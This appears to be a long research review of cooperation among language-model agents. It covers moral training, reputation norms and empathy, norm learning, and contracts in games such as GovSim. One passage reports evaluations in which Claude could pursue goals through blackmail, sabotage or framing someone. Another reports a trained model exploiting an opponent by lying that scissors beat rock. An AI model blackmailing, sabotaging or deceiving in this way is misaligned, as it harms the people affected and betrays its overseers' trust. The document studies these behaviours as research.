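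A team may also be worse off with a persuader in it. The training examples favoured cooperation even after the other team had exploited it. In the final round, a team that cooperates against a defector loses 60 points, compared with 30 if both defect, so the persuaded team does worse even though the combined score is higher. The same technique can also spread defection. A seed trained to argue for defecting cut cooperation among Llama agents from 62 to 13 per cent.

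### Prompts and default altruism

Prompting takes much less compute than training, but it was less dependable in these experiments. When Tennant and colleagues stated the moral value in the untrained model's prompt, the model did not behave as intended. Piche and colleagues used a prompt to get something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but prompting did not produce robust cooperation in their two negotiation games. Prompting can work better with stronger models. In the Red-Black Game, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a cooperative prompt influenced its team more than the trained Qwen seed did, though Kimi-K2 with a similar prompt had less influence than the seed. Developers can also combine prosocial prompts with contracts.

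Describing a situation in moral terms does not reliably make models act morally either. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), models playing prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context often failed to act morally when doing so lowered their payoffs. Models' moral judgements can also vary with the order in which considerations are presented. The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) cites an experiment in which reordering the same considerations changed the judgements of four leading models in up to 22 per cent of cases.

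Models also differ in how altruistic they are before any moral training. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, had 225 copies of one model choose where to live among nine neighbourhoods, each with room for 50. A resident's utility rises to 1 when the neighbourhood is half full, then falls more slowly as it fills further. In some conditions, agents could post and like messages on a shared board. The researchers call o1-mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B "Adaptive Egoists" and the other three models "Altruistic Optimizers". Adaptive Egoists are selfish by default but respond to social norms on the board. In the table, an altruistic move raises total utility without raising the mover's own.

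| Model | Share of best possible welfare, no board | With board | Altruistic moves, no board | With board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 86% | 93% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini | 86% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 94% | 0% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 100% | 31.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53.8% | 63.6% |

The labels don't fit some of these models well. The board made o3-mini less selfish but never altruistic. It made Qwen more altruistic, but its selfish moves also rose from 0 to 14.5 per cent. The percentages may be based on very few moves, since Gemini's figures without the board match 7 altruistic moves out of 13.

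The altruism also required little sacrifice. For example, if a resident leaves a neighbourhood of 26 for one of 23, its own utility falls from 0.98 to 0.96 while everyone else's rises by 1.42 in total, so a λ of about 0.014 is enough to justify the move. The prompts also told agents to consider the utility of the whole system, so the experiment shows how models weigh a collective goal they were given, not whether they would adopt one unprompted.

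### Moral training on other tasks

A model that cooperates in a game with four payoffs may behave quite differently in practical tasks. *Pedagogical Games* tested this by training models on moral rewards in purely numerical games and then placing them in unrelated interactive environments. Harmful actions fell by up to 35 per cent, but only after training on repeated public goods games, not two-player reciprocity games, and only when the games were suitably difficult for the model. Tennant's prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game, so this result is a reason to doubt that training on it teaches a general moral disposition. Training on more games does not always help. In Madmoun and Lahlou's experiments, a curriculum of progressively harder games lowered payoffs by 27.4 per cent in a public goods game with punishment.

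Anthropic's experiments suggest that a model generalises better when its training includes reasons as well as actions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and more such data reduced it to about 1 per cent.

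However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct on separate audits. The researchers got better results by training Claude to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. This training improved results on the original test by as much, using about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial, as misconduct was 19 per cent without a final step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

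These tests concern a single agent's misconduct, so they don't show that the same training would make groups cooperate. But they suggest a weakness in rewarding only the chosen action, as Tennant's method does, because many different values can produce the same action. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents about their intended behaviour.

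### Later training and selfish users

The effects of prosocial training also have to survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a related method, training on documents about how AI systems behave. The effects tended to disappear once the model was trained to reason, and they did not extend to more realistic tests.

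Neither experiment examined later training that rewards the model for being selfish. Piche and colleagues provide the closest evidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models they tested initially earned more than greedy agents would, but drifted towards greedy play when trained on their own rewards. The models' initial behaviour came from their ordinary training, so deliberate moral training might hold up better. Still, a developer who later optimises an agent for profit has reason to test it again.

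Selfish instructions may be easier to withstand than selfish training. In Sugarscape, Hsing and colleagues told every agent to exploit others. Dealings ended in a trade 91.5 per cent of the time in a population of trained agents and 21.6 per cent in an unmodified one. But a user who wants a selfish agent can choose another model, and competition can then drive out the kind agents.

In Trust-and-Split, this depends strongly on the type of training. If agents meet at random and a share p of them are selfish, the selfish agents earn more than agents trained on summed rewards at every value of p. They earn more than agents trained with Advantage Alignment only when p exceeds about 90 per cent, because those agents reciprocate and earn much more with each other (41.6) than a selfish agent earns with them (30.0).

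A selfish user could also train an agent against a particular opponent. When Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, the small model learned to exploit it, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock. The same kind of learner could not gain an advantage over a fixed Advantage Alignment agent and learned to cooperate with it.

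## Perspective-taking and norm recognition in groups with reputations

Advantage Alignment relies on two agents meeting repeatedly. In a large group, agents mostly meet strangers and have to rely on reputation, which worked poorly for the language models in CoopEval. One difficulty is that agents can disagree about who deserves a good reputation even when they all apply the same norm. *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin, 2019) showed mathematically that when agents disagree in this way, some norms support cooperation only if agents can judge an act from the actor's point of view.

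### Four norms for judging others

In their model, each interaction has a donor who either helps a recipient or refuses. Helping costs the donor c and gives the recipient b, which is larger than c, so helping is cooperation and refusing is defection. Some agents always help, some never help, and the rest, known as discriminators, help only recipients they consider good. Agents tend to copy the strategies of those with higher payoffs.

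Everyone also watches the others and rates each donor good or bad. Their opinions differ because each observer sees a different interaction and occasionally makes a mistake. In the main examples, 2 per cent of ratings are wrong and 2 per cent of attempts to help fail.

All four norms in the study count helping a good recipient as good and refusing one as bad. They differ when the recipient is bad:

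| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good |
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good |

Simple Standing is the "standing" norm described earlier for CoopEval. The last norm emerged from a simulation of competing groups in *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006), which gave it its name. Most researchers came to regard it as the best of the four for cooperation, but they usually assumed that everyone had the same opinion of each agent.

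### One refusal, two verdicts

Suppose Alice refuses to help Bob because she thinks he is bad, while Carol, who is watching, thinks he is good. If Carol judges Alice by her own opinion of Bob, Alice has refused to help a good recipient, which is bad under every norm. If Carol uses Alice's opinion instead, Alice has refused to help a bad recipient, which is good under Stern Judging and Simple Standing but bad under Scoring and Shunning.

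In the opposite disagreement, Alice helps Bob because she thinks he is good, but Carol thinks he is bad. Under Stern Judging and Shunning, Carol judges Alice bad if she uses her own view of Bob, but good if she uses Alice's. Across the two disagreements, perspective-taking therefore changes both verdicts under Stern Judging, one each under Simple Standing and Shunning, and neither under Scoring, which ignores the recipient's reputation.

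Radzvilavicius and colleagues define empathy, E, as the probability that an observer judges a donor using the donor's own opinion of the recipient. This is a form of cognitive empathy. Observers in the model are given the donor's opinion, whereas the Hanabi agents had to infer what their teammates knew.

A mistaken verdict can lead to others. If Carol now refuses to help Alice, anyone who thinks well of Alice may rate Carol bad. The model's equations show where this ends up in a population of discriminators:

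| Norm | Discriminators rated good, E = 0 | Discriminators rated good, E = 1 | Lone defector rated good, E = 0 | Lone defector rated good, E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 34% | 34% | 2% | 2% |
| Shunning | 2% | 34% | 2% | 2% |
| Simple Standing | 83% | 96% | 18% | 6% |
| Stern Judging | 50% | 96% | 50% | 6% |

Under Stern Judging without empathy, an agent's reputation is no more informative than a coin toss. With b = 5 and c = 1, a lone defector earns about 2.5 from one turn as donor and one as recipient, while discriminators earn about 2. With full empathy, the defector earns 0.3 and discriminators earn 3.8.

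### Cooperation under each norm

In simulations of 100 agents, average cooperation ranged from almost none to almost complete, depending on the norm and on empathy. With high empathy, Stern Judging produced the most cooperation, followed by Simple Standing and Scoring. With empathy near zero, Scoring produced the most and Stern Judging produced very little. Shunning produced the least throughout, although empathy increased cooperation under that norm too.

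Without empathy, Simple Standing does worse than it might appear from the table. Agents that always help earn about 3.7, compared with 3.3 for discriminators, so they replace some of the discriminators, and defectors can then exploit the agents that always help.

Empathy can spread if agents copy it from more successful peers. A more empathetic agent rates more of its peers as good and so helps more of them. The agent benefits if helping one more peer raises its own chance of receiving help by more than c/b, which is 20 percentage points in this example.

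Whether that happens depends on how empathetic the population already is. In a population of discriminators under Shunning, empathy rises to 1 if it starts above about 0.19. Under Stern Judging, it settles at about 0.73 if it starts above about 0.27. Below those starting points, empathy falls to 0 and defectors take over. Simple Standing cannot sustain empathy in the long run, because unconditional helpers spread and reduce the advantage of judging carefully. Under Scoring, empathy makes no difference to payoffs, so selection neither favours nor opposes it.

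### A public body that rates everyone

A group can also avoid these disagreements by adopting one shared set of reputations. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) models a body of Q observers that broadcasts a single rating for each agent. A strict body rates an agent as good only if all its members do, while a tolerant one requires only one member to do so, and thresholds in between are also possible.

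If everyone follows the body, Alice and Carol have the same opinion of Bob, so perspective-taking has no disagreement to correct. A body with one member gives the same results as full empathy, but larger bodies can do better. Under Shunning, a single observer would rate only 34 per cent of discriminators good. Two observers with a tolerant rule would rate more than 99 per cent of them good, and would rate a lone defector good only 4 per cent of the time. An agent can keep its good reputation under this rule if one observer saw it with a bad recipient but the other saw it help a good one.

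Scoring and Shunning spread bad reputations easily, so they work best with tolerant bodies. Stern Judging and Simple Standing work best with strict ones. With two strict observers under Stern Judging, the share of discriminators rated good falls only from 96 to 93 per cent, and a lone defector's chance of a good rating falls from 6 to 1 per cent.

A public body also avoids a serious weakness of empathy, that donors can lie about their opinions. Suppose a defector convinced fully empathetic observers that it considered every recipient bad. Under Stern Judging, the observers would rate it good 98 per cent of the time, and it would earn about 4.8, more than an honest discriminator's 3.8. An observer that inferred a donor's opinion from its refusal to help would be just as easy to fool.

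### When agents have reason to follow it

Once nearly everyone follows the public ratings, an agent usually does best to follow them too. If it relies on its own opinion, it will sometimes refuse to cooperate with someone publicly rated good and lose its own good reputation. The first follower is a harder case because its peers still judge privately. Radzvilavicius and colleagues put one follower among 49 private judges, all discriminators, and measured how often following spread to everyone.

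Under Stern Judging, a strict body could gain followers this way, but a tolerant one usually could not. A tolerant body rates most agents as good, so its first follower helps many agents who do not help in return, and the follower's peers still rate it as bad half the time. A strict body rates most agents as bad, so its first follower keeps the payoff it would have given up by helping. Agents therefore start following a strict body because it gives them a reason to refuse help, and cooperation comes later, when more agents share the same ratings.

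Empathetic groups often have less to gain from a public body because they already agree more. Under Simple Standing, highly empathetic groups were unlikely to adopt one. But under Shunning, a tolerant body spread only if the private judges were empathetic. The paper is inconsistent about Stern Judging. According to one passage, a strict body spreads only in groups with little empathy, but according to another, it spreads whether empathy is low or high.

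The body's members also need a reason to be honest. Suppose 100 agents each pay 1 per round to support two members, who receive 50 each. If a member has probability p of losing both its pay and a bribe B, it should refuse the bribe when (1 − p)B < 50p. The published condition omits the final p, which implies that a member would refuse a bribe below 50 even if nobody could catch it.

### Reputations with language models and learning agents

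Language models differ in the norms they apply when they judge others. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025, *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*) gave 21 models 43,200 examples of people helping or refusing each other. Nearly all the models agreed about how to treat good recipients, but for bad recipients most fell between Scoring and Simple Standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging. In simulated populations, its judgements produced the most cooperation when everyone shared the same ratings and almost none when each agent kept its own ratings. The 2019 model predicts this result for agents that do not take each other's perspective.

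Pires and colleagues also asked some models to consider what they would have done as the donor. This moved Phi-4 towards Simple Standing but Llama 3.1 8B towards Shunning. The prompts gave the judge's opinion of the recipient, not the donor's, so this did not test empathy in the earlier sense. Telling the models that their goal was to maximise cooperation moved them all towards Scoring, which is more robust when opinions differ.

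Newer models may also be too reluctant to excuse a refusal to cooperate. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges of three-player games. When a player with a good reputation had one partner with a bad reputation, the models only occasionally allowed the good player to defect. Free-riders could therefore exploit cooperation based on these models' ratings.

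Agents trained by reinforcement learning can learn to use reputations assigned by a central system. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 500 agents that knew only their own and their partner's reputations. They learned to cooperate under Stern Judging and Simple Standing but to defect under the other norms. Cooperation spread rapidly once enough agents became discriminators, and Stern Judging required fewer of them. The result also depended on the learning algorithm, because agents had to discover the value of a good reputation before defection took over.

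Agents that share a reputation system can still treat each other unfairly. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) divided learning agents into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5. The Stern Judging norm led to fair cooperation, at least when the benefit of helping was high. But in a mathematical analysis, they found that norms that treat insiders and outsiders differently can sustain a society in which the majority help only each other and the minority help nobody.

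Other researchers are trying to do without the central system. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learn how to rate their neighbours, and the ratings they receive also influence their training. The agents in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) also share their ratings with neighbours, and a norm emerges if they come to rate others in the same way.

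### Learning which authority a group follows

An agent that joins an existing group may find several bodies claiming to set the group's rules. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues (2024) built a language-model agent to identify which body the other agents treat as authoritative. They argue that punishment supports cooperation only if agents agree on what to punish, and that a recognised authority can provide this agreement. These authorities announce which actions are acceptable, unlike a public reputation body, which rates agents.

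The module works in four steps:

1. The language model suggests an action.
2. The module asks the model whether the community would criticise the action, and whether each authority would.
3. A learning rule gives more weight to authorities whose judgements match the community's.
4. The agent uses these weights to choose actions that are unlikely to attract criticism.

The learning rule is the Weighted Majority Algorithm, which reduces an authority's weight whenever its prediction is wrong. For example, suppose three authorities start with equal weight and each mistake halves it. If two of them are wrong three times in a row and the third is always right, the third ends up with 80 per cent of the total weight.

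Sarkar and colleagues tested this in Skymeadow, a simulated farming community with up to five crops. Named chieftains announce which crop to harvest, and the scripted existing members criticise anyone who harvests the wrong one. The newcomer's only instruction about how to behave is to "be a good citizen".

In the first experiment, the whole community ignored its only chieftain. The newcomer with the module still tended to obey the chieftain when only one other member was present. With five others, it almost completely stopped obeying, while an ordinary agent often continued despite the criticism. In the second experiment, the community followed one of several chieftains. The agent with the module harvested the right crop at least 90 per cent of the time in every setting, while the ordinary agent often failed to settle on it.

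The experiment made the authority fairly easy to identify. In one example, a member was criticised for "continued disobedience of Chieftain Ophilia's guidance", which names the chieftain who matters. Agents also sacrificed nothing by following the right chieftain, because the researchers told them that everyone did better by harvesting the same crop but did not model the payoffs. The results therefore show that the module helps an agent find the rule, but they don't show that the agent would follow it when defecting had a higher payoff. The researchers ran only three trials in each setting.

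### Newcomers and unwritten norms

Gillian Hadfield co-wrote *Normative Modules* and two later studies that removed the announcements. In Wynn, Satija and colleagues' *Reading the Room* (2026), a small model joins two others to answer difficult questions. The others share their reasoning only if the newcomer follows a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as including a particular symbol. Otherwise they reply "No response."

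Remembering past conversations was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norm, even with a much stronger model. Adding a module helped, but unevenly. One version used theory of mind to estimate what each member believed the norm to be. The version that did best on average edited the newcomer's message to resemble the others', without stating any rule.

This success came largely from imitation. When individual members had harmless habits that nobody enforced, the newcomers copied those too, and the modules that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. Wynn and colleagues then limited answers to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. With the strongest model running the module, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. Children, by contrast, copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside.

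*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that stronger models do more than imitate. The model being tested is a newcomer to a place such as a café, where anyone who breaks a hidden norm briefly gets a red mark that everyone can see. After the model has moved around for 200 steps, the researchers test whether it can complete a task without breaking the norm. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 per cent of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7 per cent, so its main difficulty was working out the norm, not obeying it.

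The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave every other agent an additional habit that nobody punished. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it still succeeded every time on six of the eight. However, these were its easiest norms, and a red mark on the offender is much clearer feedback than silence.

The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from watching agents comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it had to keep its distance from members of other social groups. It watched other agents break this imagined rule 173 times without punishment, but changed its mind only after it was penalised for its own move. Such an agent has to break a norm before it can learn it, so the group suffers a violation that the newcomer could have avoided by watching. Training a small model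 to choose permitted actions and judge other agents' actions raised its success on unfamiliar norms from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching.

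## Contracts between selfish and prosocial agents

Newcomers can learn unwritten rules, but an enforceable contract covers only what its parties can observe and put into words. Huang and colleagues prove that when something important falls outside the contract, no contract can lead selfish agents to the best outcome. The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows largely from its main assumption. They also had five language models negotiate contracts under selfish instructions, prosocial instructions or neither. Prosocial instructions helped more than any contract. Models with neither instruction also did well in one-off games once they had an agreement, even an unenforced one.

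### Two firms with hidden effort

In the main example, two firms use AI agents to develop software together. Each agent can work with high effort, work with low effort, or defect by contributing nothing and still using the result. A contract can ban defection, because anyone can see whether a firm contributed, but it cannot require high effort, because nobody can prove how hard an agent tried.

The table applies the payoff formula from the experiments to the opening prisoner's dilemma, with all payoffs multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions. Firm 1's payoff comes first.

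| | Firm 2: high effort | Firm 2: low effort | Firm 2: defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: high effort | 22, 22 | 19, 24 | −2, 34 |
| Firm 1: low effort | 24, 19 | 18, 18 | −6, 34 |
| Firm 1: defects | 34, −2 | 34, −6 | 10, 10 |

Without a contract, both firms defect and get 10 each. A ban on defection leaves only the four outcomes at the top left. If firm 2 works hard, firm 1 gets 22 by working hard and 24 by slacking. Payments can't remove this advantage because they can't depend on effort. A bonus of 5 for contributing would raise the payoffs to 27 and 29, so firm 1 would still get 2 more by slacking.

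Both firms working hard is therefore not an equilibrium. With these payoffs, the remaining game is closer to Chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma that Huang and colleagues compare it to. If one firm slacks, the other does better by working (19 against 18), so selfish firms reach a total of 43 out of a possible 44.

A prosociality weight can recover the last point. Slacking while the partner works hard raises an agent's own payoff by 2 and lowers the total by 1, so an agent that maximises u + λW works hard when λ is above 2. High effort is then the best choice whatever the partner does, so the firms do not need a contract.

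### States, cells and the cooperation gap

The general model starts from a set of possible states of the world. The contract's language partitions these states into groups called cells. The contract can depend on which cell the true state is in, but it must treat all states within a cell alike.

Suppose a lake holds 100 tons of fish, and each month the fish left after the catch multiply by either 1.5 or 2.5. Fishers can take 33 tons at the low rate, or 60 at the high rate, and the lake will refill. If the contract cannot refer to the rate, it cannot distinguish the two states, so they belong to the same cell and must share one cap. A cap of 33 wastes 27 tons when the rate is high, while a catch of 60 shrinks the lake to 60 tons when the rate is low. Huang and colleagues call a cell incontractible if no single combination of actions is best in all its states.

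The cooperation gap is the expected difference between the highest possible social welfare and the welfare in the best Nash equilibrium that selfish agents can reach under the contract. For the two firms, the gap is 44 − 43 = 1.

To close the gap, λ must exceed the opening section's ratio of temptation to damage for every tempting departure from the efficient outcome in every state. If there are finitely many states and actions, and every departure that tempts a selfish agent lowers welfare, a finite λ is enough.

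This result assumes that the agents know which state they are in, even though the contract can't refer to it. If the fishers don't know how fast the fish will breed, caring about each other won't let them work out how much to catch.

Prosociality also never destroys an efficient equilibrium that selfish agents already had, because an agent that left it would lower both its own payoff and the total. But prosociality can create new, inefficient equilibria. Huang and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis in which altruism made outcomes worse in congestion games, which are often used to model traffic.

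### What the proof assumes

An incontractible cell does not always produce a gap. Suppose two firms each want to use the same programming tool as the other, and the best tool depends on the project. If the contract's terms cannot depend on the project, no single choice of tool is best throughout the cell. But both firms using the right tool is an equilibrium for every project, so selfish firms can reach the best outcome without a contract that specifies the tool.

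The theorem therefore needs a stronger assumption, which Huang and colleagues call strict incontractibility. Under every available mechanism, there must be a positive probability of a state in which no efficient outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Every equilibrium in such a state falls short of the maximum, and no equilibrium in any other state can exceed it, so the average shortfall must be positive. The assumption already contains nearly all of the conclusion.

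They also derive a minimum gap for every mechanism, equal to the probability of the least likely state multiplied by the smallest welfare loss that any inefficient outcome causes. The minimum holds because every mechanism produces an inefficient outcome in at least one state and loses at least that much welfare there. But it can be tiny, so the theorem proves that a gap exists without showing that it is large enough to matter. With 1,000 equally likely states and a smallest loss of 1, the minimum is 0.001.

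The theorem's practical importance depends on when its assumption holds. Huang and colleagues prove that the assumption holds in strict dilemmas when defection leaves the same evidence as cooperation, since any payment is then the same for both. It also holds when the largest possible penalty is smaller than the temptation, as with a fine below 1 in the opening prisoner's dilemma. They write that real contracts are incomplete because courts cannot verify some facts, people do not bother to write clauses for unlikely events, and some clauses are too expensive to enforce.

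The assumption fails if a contract can depend on everything relevant, or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. The two firms cannot check each other's effort, but they might be able to test the finished software. Fining each firm 3 whenever the software falls short would reduce the payoff from slacking while the other works hard from 24 to 21, below the 22 from working hard. The assumption also fails for CoopEval's payment contracts, because CoopEval's software had access to every action. Tewolde and colleagues note that some payment contracts can rule out inefficient equilibria, though they may divide the gains very unequally.

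The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole made a more general objection in 1999. They argued that parties who can predict the possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate can write a contract in terms of those payoffs, without describing future events. Other economists doubt that real parties can meet these conditions. In the abstract of the May 2026 version, Huang and colleagues claim only that no "realistic" mechanism can remove the loss, and they changed "realistic" to "common" in the conference version. These qualifications are important because the proof doesn't cover every possible mechanism.

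### Hidden effort in language models

The first experiment used one-off prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts framed as stories about AI safety. In one story, two companies that rent out AI models decide whether to enforce safeguards against fraud, and whether to put real work into them. Two copies of the same model played each game. The models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B.

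Before playing, the agents could negotiate for up to five turns, but they could not mention effort in the contract. In one condition, they knew that nobody would enforce the contract. In another, a coding model turned it into a program that could fine players, transfer payoffs between them or override their choice to defect. The program could not see or change their effort.

The table shows the percentage of games in which both agents cooperated with high effort, averaged over the five models.

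| Game and contract | Selfish instructions | No instructions | Prosocial instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, unenforced | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, none | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Stag hunt, enforced | 32% | 82% | 98% |
| Stag hunt, unenforced | 17% | 94% | 99.5% |
| Stag hunt, none | 15% | 28% | 100% |

Huang and colleagues call this measure efficiency. It counts a game as a failure if one agent works hard and the other slacks, even though the two firms in the example would then have 43 of the possible 44 points, so it doesn't measure the share of possible welfare that the agents achieved. The loss is smaller when measured by payoffs. Selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63 per cent of what prosocial agents earned without a contract in the prisoner's dilemma, and 87 per cent in the stag hunt.

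The largest differences are between agents with opposite instructions. The prosocial agents were told to maximise the total payoff and given a list of all the payoffs, so their near-perfect scores mainly show that they could follow instructions. The agents with no instructions are better evidence of how a deployed model might behave. In the prisoner's dilemma, they rarely reached the best outcome without a contract, but came close to the prosocial agents when they had one. Enforcing the contract made almost no difference.

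The wording of the prompt may be part of the reason. A sample prompt for agents with an agreement includes the instruction "Honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms." But the terms didn't cover effort, so agents that worked hard were doing more than they had agreed to.

In the simpler games without hidden effort, the difference between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts was only 16 percentage points and could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues conclude that contracts and prosociality are substitutes when a contract can cover everything relevant and complements when it cannot. Prosociality makes up for what the contract leaves out, but if "complements" means that each makes the other more effective, the results with hidden effort suggest the opposite. In the prisoner's dilemma, prosocial instructions add 99.5 points without a contract and 61 with an enforced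 one. A contract adds almost nothing for agents that are already prosocial.

The agents with no instructions provide better evidence of complementarity. An unenforced agreement raised their score by 80 points, compared with 10 points for selfish agents. The agreement seems to have worked mainly on models that were willing to cooperate but did not by default.

### Estimating how prosocial a model is

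Huang and colleagues also estimated each model's λ from its choices in the simpler games, without a contract or instructions about whose payoff to maximise. Their method assumes that an agent usually chooses the action with the higher expected u + λW but sometimes makes mistakes. A second parameter, β, measures how consistent the agent is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at high values it almost always takes the better action. The last two columns of the table show how often uninstructed agents reached the best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort.

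| Model | λ | 95% interval for λ | β | No contract | Unenforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.10 | 3.28–10 | 0.50 | 44% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.11 | 0–0.36 | 4.26 | 0% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 0–0 | 2.30 | 2% | 98% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0–0.05 | 7.19 | 0% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0–0.20 | 9.63 | 0% | 59% |

The estimate for GPT-4o is imprecise because a high λ and a low β are hard to tell apart. The published estimates predict that GPT-4o would cooperate 63 per cent of the time in the opening prisoner's dilemma, but so does a λ of 7.2 with a β of 0.25. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the λ of 4.10 as a cautious lower estimate. A negative λ would fit GPT-5.4 mini best, meaning that it acted as if it preferred a lower total, but the method does not allow negative values.

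Four of the five models look selfish on this measure, and Huang and colleagues conclude that developers have to make models prosocial deliberately. The last column makes me doubt that λ is a fixed property of a model. An unenforced agreement leaves every payoff unchanged, so an agent with λ = 0 should ignore it, but with one Gemma went from never reaching the best outcome to always reaching it. A developer who measured λ in one setting could badly misjudge how the model would behave in another.

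### The GovSim fishery

The second experiment builds on GovSim, a simulation that *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced to test whether language models can manage a shared resource. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and fishing ends. Otherwise the simulation lasts 12 months.

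A full lake refills each month if the agents take no more than 50 tons in total, or 10 each. If one agent takes an extra ton, the lake starts the next month 2 tons short, and the group has to catch 2 tons less to restore it. If they share this loss equally, the agent gains 1 ton and loses 0.4, a net gain of 0.6, while the group's total catch falls by 1. An agent therefore has reason to hold back if its λ is above 0.6.

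In 2024, most models emptied the lake almost immediately. The best, GPT-4o, lasted all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs across the fishery and two equivalent scenarios. Agents overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they could not communicate.

Piatti and colleagues then tried a prompt based on universalisation, the moral test "What if everybody does that?" The prompt stated that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. This lengthened survival by four months on average. But the given amount was the sustainable limit, which the agents would otherwise have had to work out themselves, so the experiment can't show whether they responded to the moral idea or to the number.

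Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found the same pattern in the fishery. With the prompt, GPT-4o-mini lasted 12 months instead of one, while DeepSeek-V3 lasted 12 months with or without it. They also tested a reversed scenario in which housemates had to remove accumulating rubbish. Most models that had failed in the fishery succeeded in this version, although the mathematics was the same, so an inability to do the sums does not fully explain their failures in the fishery.

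Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added monthly elections in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. Candidates with different attitudes to others' welfare proposed fishing policies, and the winner's policy guided the group but was not binding. Elected leadership raised social welfare by 55 per cent and survival time by 129 per cent. Agents most often elected prosocial candidates, who wanted to maximise the group's reward.

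### Contracts on the lake

Huang and colleagues extended this version so that agents could negotiate contracts. Each month the agents discussed rules for up to ten turns, and a proposal took effect if three of the five agents voted for it. As before, groups had either no contract, an unenforced contract, or one that software enforced. The number of prosocial agents ranged from none to five. The fish always doubled in half of the 900 runs, and grew by a factor of either 1.5 or 2.5, chosen at random, in the rest.

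Averaged over all the contract conditions, replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons (the maximum is 600 tons when the fish always double). Groups also lasted about four months longer. Unenforced contracts raised the catch by about 30 tons. Enforced contracts lowered it by 28 tons when the fish always doubled and made no clear difference when growth was random.

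When the fish always double, agents could easily have written the best contract, which limits each agent to 10 tons. The enforced contracts failed mainly because agents set limits that were far too low. One GPT-4o contract limited each agent to 1.5 tons until the lake reached 75 tons. At 70 tons, each agent could have taken 4 tons and the lake would still have refilled. The contract also set no limit above 75 tons, when selfish agents had the most to take.

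Groups with enforced contracts lasted 8.3 months on average, compared with 6.2 for selfish groups without contracts. They also caught less in total, so they must have caught much less each month. Huang and colleagues report that efficiency fell from 84 to 65 per cent, but this is hard to interpret because their formula compares the catch with what was sustainable given the fish actually in the lake. A group that took everything in the first month would therefore score 100 per cent.

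Agents rarely corrected a bad contract. A contract stayed in force until a majority replaced it, and agents renegotiated in only 12 per cent of the rounds in which the contract was clearly inefficient. Prosocial agents had the same problem, and their concern for the group did not help much when the contract was poor. In one set of five runs with random growth, groups of prosocial GPT-4o agents with enforced contracts always kept the fish stock from collapsing, but in three of the runs each agent caught only about one ton a month.

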